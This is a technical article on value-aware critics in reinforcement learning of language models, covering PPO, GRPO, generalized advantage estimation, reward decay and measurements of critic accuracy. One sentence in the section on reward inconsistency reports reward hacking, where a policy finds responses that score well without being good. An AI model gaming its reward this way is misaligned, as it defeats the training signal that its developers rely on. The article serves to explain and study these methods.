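# Value-aware critics in the reinforcement learning of language models

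## What a critic does when a language model is trained by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to do mathematics, write programs and use software tools. In these fields a program can often check the result, so scores are easy to produce. But the model usually receives only one score, at the end of an answer that can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and that score does not show which tokens deserve credit or blame.

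A critic is a second neural network that predicts how likely the model is to succeed from a given point in an unfinished answer. If the prediction rises after a step, the step probably helped. Critics were a standard part of training until early 2025, when many developers dropped them because they take a lot of compute to run and often predict poorly on long answers. Other researchers have since tried to repair or redesign the critic. Their approach is called value-aware because they design for the critic's accuracy rather than treating it as a by-product of training. Researchers still dispute how much these methods improve on training without a critic.

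### From a score to an update

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ is a complete sampled answer, including any reasoning the model writes first. The prefix, or state, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written before position $t$. The outcome reward $R$ is the single score given at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model of that name, describes a typical arrangement for mathematics, in which a rule compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

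The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ points towards parameters that make the token $y_t$ more likely, and $\Psi_t$ sets the size of the update and whether it makes the token more or less likely. The simplest choice is $\Psi_t=R$ for every token. This gives the right update on average, but, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the variance is high because two responses that share a good step can end differently by chance.

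Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. A baseline is a number $b(s_t)$ that depends on the prefix but not on the token that comes next. It leaves the average update alone, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so that an equal push on every one of them cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]=b(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)=0$$

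Suppose a model solves a problem nine times in ten. With raw rewards, each success gets +1 and each failure gets 0, even though the rare failure is more informative. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 changes these values to +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure.

The natural baseline is the value of the prefix, $V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s_t]$, which is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there. When rewards are 1 or 0, this value is the chance of success. A token's advantage is how much better it was than the policy's average choice at that point. Adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so the true advantage is the change in value, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. For the last token, $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$.

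The true values are unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate them. It can have the policy finish the same prefix many times and then average the rewards, which gives a Monte Carlo value. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses these averages as the ground truth for evaluating critics, but computing them throughout every training response would take an enormous amount of extra generation.

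The critic, written $V_\phi$, replaces all that sampling with one prediction per prefix. In the usual design it is a copy of a language model whose last layer gives a single number instead of token probabilities. It learns by shrinking the squared difference between its prediction and a target, most simply the reward that the response went on to earn. A common gauge of its fit is the explained variance,

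$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target}-V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}$$

which is 1 for a perfect fit to the target and 0 for a critic that does no better than a constant guess.

### Bootstrapping and generalized advantage estimation

A critic can serve purely as a baseline, in which case the signal for a token is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$. Its later predictions can also replace the observed reward, which is called bootstrapping. The signal is then $V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$, whatever happens at the end of the response.

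The usual formula for advantages, generalized advantage estimation or GAE, blends these two options. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed it for simulated walking robots, where an action and its effect on the reward may also lie far apart. GAE starts from one-step differences,

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

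where $r_t$ is $R$ at the last token and 0 everywhere else, and where the value after the last token counts as 0. It then adds them up with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

The original formula also has a discount factor for delayed rewards, which language-model training commonly sets to 1. At $\lambda=0$ only the first term remains, so the signal is the one-step difference. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum equals $R-V_\phi(s_t)$. Settings in between average estimates that extend one, two, three or more tokens ahead before using the critic's prediction. With a fixed $\lambda$ below 1, the final reward has less weight the further away it is.

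The choice of $\lambda$ trades noise against bias. At $\lambda=1$ the update is noisy but correct on average, however inaccurate the critic is. Below 1 it is less noisy, but an inaccurate critic biases it. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous because more samples reduce noise but not bias, and bias can lead training to settle on a poor solution. Shan and colleagues argue that the value model can be imperfect because its estimates are baselines, which leave the training objective unchanged in expectation. This is true of any critic at $\lambda=1$, but when $\lambda<1$ the algorithm bootstraps, and it is guaranteed only for an accurate critic.

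### A wrong answer in three steps

Suppose, for example, that a model is working on a problem it solves half the time, so the value of the prompt is 0.5. Its first step is a useful substitution, from which it would succeed three times in four. Its second step contains an algebra slip, which it would correct only one time in four. This time it doesn't, the third step states a wrong answer, and the final reward is 0. Suppose also that each step is one token and, generously, that the critic's values are all exact.

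| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Useful substitution | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2. Algebra slip | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 3. Wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 (the reward) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At $\lambda=1$ each entry is the reward minus the value before the step, and all three steps lose probability, including the good first step. At $\lambda=0$ each entry is the change in value, and the first step gains probability. For settings in between, the first step's entry is $0.25-0.5\lambda-0.25\lambda^2$, which turns negative once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.41. At 0.95, a common default, it is −0.45.

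The $\lambda=1$ signal is still correct on average. Of the responses that begin with the same substitution, three in four succeed and give it a signal of $1-0.5=+0.5$, while one in four fails and gives it $-0.5$. The average is $+0.25$, which is the substitution's true advantage. With $\lambda=1$, it takes many responses to estimate the value that an exact critic gives from one.

### PPO and GRPO

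Most work on the subject compares two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard method with a critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to get several updates out of one batch of samples. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the samples, and further updates can push it much too far. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$ between a token's present probability and its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes

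$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability helps only until the ratio reaches 0.8. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects the move at full strength. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping or any other restraint averaged −0.39.

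This objective does not depend on how $\hat A_t$ is computed. PPO normally computes it with GAE, and therefore trains a critic alongside the policy. Zheng and colleagues count four networks in training on human preferences: the policy, the critic, a reward model that imitates human judgments, and a frozen reference model that keeps the policy from drifting too far.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps a clipped objective and removes the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them all, and gives every token of response $i$ the same advantage:

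$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If half the group succeeded, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the failed response of the example gets $(0-0.5)/0.5=-1$ on every token. The useful substitution gets the same penalty as the slip, so of the three signals, only GAE at $\lambda=0$ credits the good first step. Shan and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a response whose early steps are right and whose final answer is wrong. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that GRPO also gets no signal from a group whose responses all get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it weights prompts differently depending on how much their rewards vary.

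*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing the critic leaves two sets of model weights instead of three, one for the policy and one for the reference model. But GRPO requires sampling more responses per question, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

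DeepSeek's researchers later also argued that a model reasoning at length may reflect, revise and contradict what it wrote earlier, so the beginning of a response is a poor guide to its end. In their own test on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default $\lambda=0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda=1$. Much of the gap, however, came from the choice of $\lambda$, though tuning $\lambda$ also takes computation.

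### How critics went out of use and came back

Developers first used PPO to train language models on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text continuation and summaries, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it with a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, extended the method to general instructions and started the critic from a copy of the reward model, a practice that later caused problems. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 showed how well GRPO could work on reasoning tasks, and the open-source community largely abandoned critics, according to Wei and colleagues. Critics began to return within weeks. In March, Yuan, Yue and colleagues, in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse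 in Long-CoT?* (2025), traced PPO's failures on long responses to the way developers initialized and trained the critic. In April *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, reported that a critic-based method outperformed critic-free ones on a mathematics contest. By 2026 developers were again using a critic to train at least one large model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that needs only one response per prompt and was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Earlier GLM models were trained with GRPO, but according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the tasks had grown so long that the team split attempts into pieces and could no longer average them easily. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic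 Optimization*, tested a set of small fixes to critic-based training one by one, and in October *Li²SAO* (2026) addressed the errors that a critic makes when it starts training uncalibrated. In November Wei and colleagues argued that neither critic-based nor critic-free training is always preferable.

### Three sources of reward inconsistency

The case for a critic depends on whether the signal a token receives agrees with the token's true effect on the expected reward. We call disagreement between the two "reward inconsistency", and it has three sources.

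The reward itself can be wrong. If the answer in the example was correct and a faulty checker marked it wrong, the reward should have been 1 and the advantages at $\lambda=1$ should have been +0.5, +0.25 and +0.75, so every computed advantage has the wrong sign. With exact values and $\lambda=0$, the error would affect only the last step. But a real critic learns from the same checker, so a systematic mistake will also affect its predicted values. Learned reward models are open to a related failure, reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. DeepSeek's researchers saw enough reward hacking in large-scale training to avoid learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

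Return noise is chance variation in the final reward among continuations of the same prefix. After the useful substitution, the reward is 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.43, well above the 0.25 that the step is worth. Even though every score is correct, a single outcome is weak evidence about a single step. The remedy is either more samples or a critic good enough to bootstrap from.

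Distorted credit is error that enters when the algorithm turns the final reward into a signal for each token. Suppose the critic estimates the value after the substitution as 0.4 instead of 0.75. At $\lambda=0$, the good step now gets −0.1, and the slip gets −0.15 instead of −0.5. More samples will not help, because the critic makes the same error each time. GRPO distorts credit differently, by penalizing the whole response for one slip. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, this error doesn't change the direction of the average update, so training just needs more samples. Under bootstrapping, a critic's errors may change that direction.

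This classification is the report's own, and the papers use different terms. In them, "variance" mostly means return noise, and "bias" usually refers to a critic's errors, which distort credit. "Credit assignment" can cover both.

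## What the mathematics says about long responses

Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary PPO typically failed in the same way on models that reason at length. As soon as training started, responses became much shorter and accuracy on validation problems fell. A rule scored only the final answer, so the rewards were unlikely to favour short responses, and the researchers looked at the advantages instead. They traced the failure to starting the critic as a copy of a reward model and using GAE with $\lambda=0.95$, two habits that developers had carried over from training on human preferences. A little algebra shows how both distort credit.

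### A critic copied from a reward model

A reward model and a critic both take text as input and output one number, but they estimate different things. Developers train a reward model on complete responses, which it scores at the final token. It tends to give half a response a low score because the response is incomplete. A critic should instead predict the reward that the policy's finished response will receive, which may be high even if the policy has written very little.

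A copied critic's values therefore tend to rise over the response, whether or not the reasoning improves. This makes each one-step difference $\delta_t$ slightly too high, and GAE adds these differences together. When Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against position, the earliest tokens had the largest upward bias. A per-token penalty for drifting from the reference model could offset some of this bias, but it is essentially zero at the start of training.

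Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking responses to this pattern, but inflated advantages don't shorten responses by themselves. If every possible next token gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels, just as a baseline does. The shortening depends on how the bonus for stopping compares with the bonus for continuing.

Suppose a prefix ends about 1,000 tokens before the usual end of a response. From there, the model succeeds with probability 0.2 if it answers immediately and 0.5 if it keeps reasoning. It rarely stops at this point, so the prefix's value is about 0.5 and the true advantage of stopping is −0.3. Suppose also that a copied critic assigns the prefix a value of 0.1, and that its values rise linearly to 0.5 over the next 1,000 tokens, or by 0.0004 per token. For simplicity, we treat stopping as a single token.

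| Critic and setting | Average signal for stopping | Average signal for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critic | −0.3 | 0 |
| Copied critic, λ = 1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Copied critic, λ = 0.95 | +0.1 | +0.008 |

At $\lambda=1$ the low value of the prefix raises both signals by 0.4, so the signal for stopping is still lower by the correct 0.3. At $\lambda=0.95$ stopping again gets +0.1, because the reward arrives immediately. A reward 1,000 tokens away has almost no weight, so continuing gets only the sum of the small rises in value, $0.0004/(1-0.95)=0.008$, and training now favours stopping. In this example the copied critic causes harm only when combined with the low $\lambda$.

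Yuan and colleagues describe the bias as accumulating along the response, but at $\lambda=0.95$ the weights add up to only $1/(1-0.95)=20$, so a token's excess advantage is about 20 times the nearby rise in value per token. If the values rose at a constant rate, almost every token would have the same excess. If the earliest tokens have the largest excess, the critic's values must rise fastest near the start.

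### How the final reward fades

The second fault, which Yuan and colleagues call reward signal decay, would remain even if the critic started well. With a single reward at the end of the response, GAE multiplies the last difference, $R-V_\phi(s_T)$, by $\lambda^{T-t}$. This weight shrinks exponentially with distance:

| λ | 100 tokens from the end | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
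| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5×10⁻²³ | 2×10⁻²²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 4×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 5×10⁻⁵ |

The default of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate during an episode and make the total noisy. A reasoning task has one reward, which at this setting has practically no direct effect on most of the response.

The decay affects the critic as well as the policy, because many implementations build the critic's training target from the same sum:

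$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t)=V_\phi(s_t)+\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

If the critic predicts 0.3 everywhere, its target 1,000 tokens before the end is 0.3 plus $5\times10^{-23}$ times the final error. The loss there is practically zero whether the answer was right or wrong, so nothing corrects the prediction. Such targets also make the critic look more accurate than it is. When Qi and colleagues trained a critic on them at $\lambda=0.99$, its explained variance rapidly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable.

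Information about the reward can still travel backwards, but slowly. At $\lambda=0.95$, a target reaches about 20 tokens ahead on average, so each round of refitting moves a correction back by about 20 tokens, and crossing a 10,000-token response would take about 500 rounds. A neural network generalizes between similar prefixes, which may speed this up, but the policy changes meanwhile. The targets also change whenever the critic does, and Yuan and colleagues note that this kind of training tends to be unstable.

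Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, draw a different conclusion about length from the same decay. When $\lambda<1$, the final surprise $R-V_\phi(s_T)$ contributes about

$$\frac{R-V_\phi(s_T)}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

to the average advantage of a response of $T$ tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise of −1 costs 0.2 per token in a 100-token response but only 0.02 in a 1,000-token one. They conclude that wrong answers push PPO towards longer responses and right answers towards shorter ones. As a test, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so that every response received −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer.

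The theorem of Fatemi and colleagues seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose mostly failing models wrote less and less, but the two analyses assume different critics. The theorem treats each value difference before the last one as an error of at most $\epsilon$, and these errors can add up to $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ in the average. They can outweigh the reward term once $\epsilon$ exceeds the final surprise divided by $T$, which is 0.001 for a surprise of 1 and 1,000 tokens. The climb in a copied critic's values can easily be of that order, so the theorem suits a critic whose values stay nearly flat until the end. The theorem also compares the losses of whole responses, whereas an update changes the probabilities of tokens. A failure acts more directly by penalizing the last few tokens, including the one that ends the response, which makes the model less likely to stop there.

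Fatemi and colleagues also warn that at $\lambda=1$ the error in the average loss can grow in proportion to the response's length. This is an upper bound, and it is loose for long responses. The intermediate predictions cancel at $\lambda=1$, so if a critic's outputs stay between 0 and 1, its error cannot exceed 1 at any length.

### Pretraining the critic and decoupling GAE

To fix the bad start, Yuan and colleagues pretrain the critic. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the critic to predict each response's observed reward from every prefix. The prediction with the smallest average squared error for a prefix is the average reward of its continuations, which is by definition the prefix's value. Because the policy is frozen, this value doesn't change while the critic learns it. They save the critic when its loss and explained variance indicate convergence, then start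 the real training with it. After pretraining, they no longer saw the collapse in length.

The critic's pretraining loss fell in two phases. Yuan and colleagues interpret the first, rapid drop as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slower second phase as the critic learning which tokens are better than others. An experiment in *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a paper about agents that work over many turns, suggests that even a critic that hasn't learned to distinguish better tokens can prevent an early collapse. Training collapsed immediately when the critic started from random values, but either warming up the critic or setting its initial output to 0.1 prevented this. The second result is consistent with the mathematics, because a constant critic has no false climb. Every difference except the last is zero, so the early signals are weak but not misleading.

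Pretraining fits the critic to the initial policy, and its values go out of date as the policy improves. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) propose pretraining on responses from several policies so that the critic adapts better. Hou and colleagues considered the critic's poor initialization a major bottleneck and greatly enlarged the set of pretraining responses.

To keep the reward from fading, Yuan and colleagues use two settings of $\lambda$, a method they call decoupled GAE. The critic's targets use $\lambda=1$, so every prefix is trained toward the full observed reward, however far it is from the end of the response. The policy's advantages still use a lower value, such as 0.95, to reduce noise.

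This noise reduction can be large. When the critic is exact, successive changes in value are uncorrelated, and the variance of an advantage is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{2l}\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta_{t+l})$$

If all the changes have the same variance and 1,000 tokens remain, the variance at $\lambda=0.95$ is about 1% of the variance at $\lambda=1$. The changes may be correlated when the critic is inaccurate, so Yuan and colleagues' formula includes covariance terms.

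The critic can tolerate noisy targets because it learns by regression. The targets are right on average, so the noise cancels with enough examples. According to Yuan and colleagues, the policy is more sensitive to noise, and their own runs went better with the policy's $\lambda$ slightly below 1 than at 1. Setting the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 has since become common. Hou and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and *Li²SAO* all do it.

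### Does an arbitrary critic add bias?

To justify using two settings, Yuan and colleagues argue that one can use any value function in the policy gradient without adding bias. In their proof, they rewrite the GAE advantage as a weighted average of returns computed over different numbers of future tokens, minus the baseline $V_\phi(s_t)$. They then drop the baseline, which is correct, but the remaining returns also contain the critic's predictions, which depend on the token the policy chose.

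Let $e(s)=V_\phi(s)-V(s)$ be the critic's error at a prefix, and let $A_t$ be the true advantage. Taking the average over all continuations after the token $y_t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t\mid s_t,y_t]-A_t=-e(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+k})\mid s_t,y_t]$$

for a response of fixed length. The first term on the right is the baseline's error. It is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels in the policy gradient. The sum contains the errors that enter through bootstrapping, which can differ from one token to another. At $\lambda=1$ the factor $1-\lambda$ removes them. Below 1, they bias the gradient unless they happen to be equal for all next tokens. Schulman and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 2015.

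If two possible next tokens are equally likely and both lead to a value of 0.5, the true advantage of each is zero. But suppose the critic gives 0.7 after the first and 0.3 after the second. At $\lambda=0$, the first token always gets +0.2 and the second −0.2, so training moves the policy towards the first for no benefit. At $\lambda=1$, both signals average zero. At $\lambda=0.95$, GAE reduces the bias from isolated errors much more than from persistent ones. If the critic is wrong at just that one prefix, the bias is $0.05\times0.2=0.01$. If it stays wrong for the next 100 tokens, perhaps because it overrates a certain style of argument, the bias is 0.199, almost as large as at $\lambda=0$.

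Decoupling the critic's $\lambda$ from the policy's is still sound, because the true value of a prefix does not depend on $\lambda$. A critic trained with $\lambda=1$ therefore has the right target whatever $\lambda$ the policy uses. Any bias in the policy gradient comes from the critic's remaining error and the policy's own $\lambda$, not from the mismatch between the two settings.

*SeeUPO* (2026) bounds the bias of GAE in terms of the critic's largest error, $\epsilon_{\max}$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the bound is

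$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\epsilon_{\max}$$

As $\gamma$ nears its usual value of 1, this bound approaches $2\epsilon_{\max}$ for every fixed $\lambda$ below 1. Half of the bound comes from the baseline's error, which doesn't affect the policy gradient. The other half is the worst-case error from bootstrapping over an infinite sequence. In a finite response, the bootstrapped predictions have a total weight of $1-\lambda^{T-t}$, so a $\lambda$ close enough to 1 reduces this error.

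According to Venkatraman and colleagues, a baseline can use information the policy cannot see without biasing the gradient if that information is independent of the next token given the prefix. A reference answer meets this condition, but the response's reward and later tokens generally do not. The paper sets $\lambda=1$ for both the policy and the critic in its main experiments to keep the gradient unbiased.

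*Darwin Mobile Agent* includes a small test of bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic. System crashes cut some of the agents' attempts short. In theory, the critic should estimate the value of the rest of the attempt, but counting that value as zero led to faster learning and higher final success rates. The paper's explanation is that a predictable, pessimistic bias may be safer than an unreliable prediction.

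### Adapting λ to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda$ weights the reward very differently in short and long responses. Length-adaptive GAE, which *VAPO* introduced, sets $\lambda$ separately for each response. The weights $1,\lambda,\lambda^2,\dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. *VAPO* makes this sum proportional to the response's length $L$, with a constant $\alpha$ that the developer chooses:

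$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha L\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

For the first token the observed reward then has a weight of about

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\Big)^{L}\approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

which no longer depends on the length. *VAPO* set $\alpha$ to 0.05, Qi and colleagues to 0.4, and Hou and colleagues to 1.5, a value that *Li²SAO* also uses. Each cell of the following table gives $\lambda$ and then the first token's weight on the observed reward:

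| Tokens in the response | α = 0.05 | α = 0.4 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8; 3×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.975; 0.08 | 0.9933; 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.98; 2×10⁻⁹ | 0.9975; 0.08 | 0.99933; 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.998; 2×10⁻⁹ | 0.99975; 0.08 | 0.999933; 0.51 |

The formula makes reliance on the critic nearly independent of response length, but not small. At *VAPO*'s setting of $\alpha=0.05$, the first token depends almost entirely on the critic at every length, and $\lambda$ is below the old default of 0.95 for responses shorter than 400 tokens. Averaged over all tokens of a long response, the observed reward has a weight of about 5% at $\alpha=0.05$, 37% at 0.4 and 73% at 1.5.

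On long responses, *VAPO*'s formula makes each advantage cover more of the tokens ahead before it relies on a prediction. In a 10,000-token response, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 covers about 20 tokens on average, while the formula with $\alpha=0.05$ covers about 500, enough to include the result of a step or two of reasoning. The reward also reaches a fixed share of the response. According to Wei and colleagues, the reward's weight at a token is about $e^{-f/\alpha}$, where $f$ is the token's distance from the end as a fraction of the response. With $\alpha=0.05$, this weight is more than 1% for the last 23% of the tokens, or 2,300 out of 10,000, compared with only the last 90 or so with a fixed 0.95. The reward still doesn't directly reach the early tokens, so that can't be the reason if the formula helps on long responses.

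Very short responses need an exception because the formula gives a negative $\lambda$ when $\alpha L$ is less than 1. At *VAPO*'s setting, this happens below 20 tokens. *Li²SAO* restricts $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1, and Wei and colleagues set it to zero for very short episodes in their simulated control tasks.

A subtler problem is that $L$ is known only when the response is finished, and it may be related to whether the answer is right. Fatemi and colleagues found that one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens on correct answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 11,519 on incorrect ones. At $\alpha=0.05$, a change in value 500 tokens ahead would have a weight of 0.06 in a response of the shorter length and 0.42 in one of the longer length. Falls in value would then tend to get more weight than rises. With a fixed $\lambda$ and an exact critic, later changes in value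 average zero and add no bias. With length-adaptive weights, they can add bias even if the critic is exact. A larger $\alpha$ reduces the difference between the weights by moving both closer to 1.

The useful values of $\lambda$ are so close to 1 that an ordinary search can miss them. For responses of 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues tried $\lambda=0.4^{1/8192}\approx0.999888$, which gives the reward 40% of its weight at the first token. This did significantly better than $\lambda=1$ on a set of reasoning puzzles, although the two values differ by only about one part in 10,000. Earlier comparisons, including DeepSeek's, often tested 1 against 0.95 or another value low enough to eliminate the reward signal. Such tests show that heavy bootstrapping is harmful, but not that $\lambda=1$ is best.

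Another option is to bootstrap at fewer tokens. In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) object that length-adaptive GAE still relies on inaccurate predictions at every token. Their method applies $\lambda$ only at tokens the policy gave a low probability, which they take as signs of a new reasoning step. The reward's weight then depends on the number of steps. If a 10,000-token response has 100 of these low-probability tokens, the reward's weight in the first token's advantage at $\lambda=0.95$ is about 0.006 instead of $2\times10^{-223}$.

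To support this, Gong and colleagues derive a bound on the bias at the first token. It assumes segments of equal length $M$ and a critic whose possible error grows exponentially with distance from the end, by a factor of $e$ every $\beta$ tokens. The bound is then the largest possible error at the start of the response multiplied by

$$1+\frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}$$

With $\beta=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.95$, this factor is 1.98 when every token is its own segment and 1.32 when segments have 100 tokens. Longer segments reduce the second term, which comes from bootstrapping. The first term, 1, is the baseline error and is harmless. These figures assume exponential growth, and skipping predictions helps much less if a critic is just as unreliable near the end of a response as at the beginning.

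### How accurate the critic must be

The same mathematics gives a rough standard for the critic's accuracy. With an exact critic, the variances of the changes in value along a response add up to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25 when rewards are 0 or 1. Over 10,000 tokens, the typical change is therefore no larger than $\sqrt{0.25/10{,}000}=0.005$. If a critic's errors after two possible next tokens differ by 0.01, and the difference persists, heavy bootstrapping can add a bias twice as large as a typical token's true effect. If only 100 tokens decide the outcome, the typical change at each could be as large as 0.05, so the critic can be less accurate.

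All of these results take the critic's error as given. They show which errors matter and how $\lambda$ weights them, but not how large the errors are in a real critic or how long they persist. To measure this, researchers have to run the policy many times from the same prefix and compare the average reward with the critic's prediction.

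## Measurements of critics against repeated continuations

A single finished response cannot show whether a critic's prediction was right. If the critic gives a prefix a value of 0.75 and the response then fails, the prediction may still be correct, because a value of 0.75 means that about one continuation in four is expected to fail. Researchers therefore need the prefix's Monte Carlo value to test the critic.

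When rewards are 0 or 1, the average of $K$ continuations from a prefix with value $V$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. For a prefix with a value of 0.5, that is 0.11 with 20 continuations, 0.044 with 128 and 0.031 with 256. These errors are small enough to detect a step that halves the chance of success, but not the effect of most single tokens. In a 10,000-token response, the typical change in value is at most about 0.005 per token. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring prefixes to 0.005 would take about 20,000 continuations from each. Researchers therefore compare prefixes separated by a whole reasoning step or a fixed fraction of the response.

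### Sampled values in place of a critic

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) found that PPO's critic often gave imprecise estimates and failed to tell promising steps from unproductive ones. They suggest that this could explain why simpler methods that don't credit individual steps do about as well as PPO. They also measured the effect of each step using continuations, and found that most steps barely changed the chance of success on part of the MATH problem set. In one example, a single step decided the outcome, and the model always finished correctly after it.

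The paper's method, VinePPO, trains the policy on sampled values instead of a critic's predictions. It estimates the value before and after each step from fresh continuations and uses the difference as the training signal for every token in the step. These estimates are noisy but unbiased. In the earlier example, where a useful substitution raises the value from 0.5 to 0.75, ten continuations on each side would give an average difference of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.21. The noise averages out over many responses, unlike a critic's errors.

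On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, VinePPO consistently outperformed PPO. It needed as little as a third of the time to reach the same accuracy, even though it had to generate the extra continuations. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so the policy learned more than the answers to its training problems.

The number of extra tokens needed to sample continuations grows with the square of the response's length. Suppose a developer samples $K$ continuations every $g$ tokens. A response of $T$ tokens has $T/g$ sampling points, and the average continuation is about $T/2$ tokens long, so sampling takes about $KT^2/(2g)$ extra tokens. With ten continuations every 100 tokens, a 500-token response takes 12,500 extra tokens, or 25 times its own length. A 10,000-token response takes 5 million, or 500 times its length. For long reasoning, sampled values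 are therefore more practical for testing critics than for replacing them.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested critics against repeated continuations. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics, using PPO at $\lambda=1$. For the evaluation, they took 64 responses and marked 20 points in each, one at every 5% of its length. The last point is the end of the response, where the value is simply the reward. At each of the other 19 points, they sampled 128 continuations, then added batches of 64 until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 on either side or the total reached 256.

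The sampled values often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's predictions hardly moved. Some predictions moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this mismatch value flattening, and it appeared at different stages of training, in both correct and incorrect responses.

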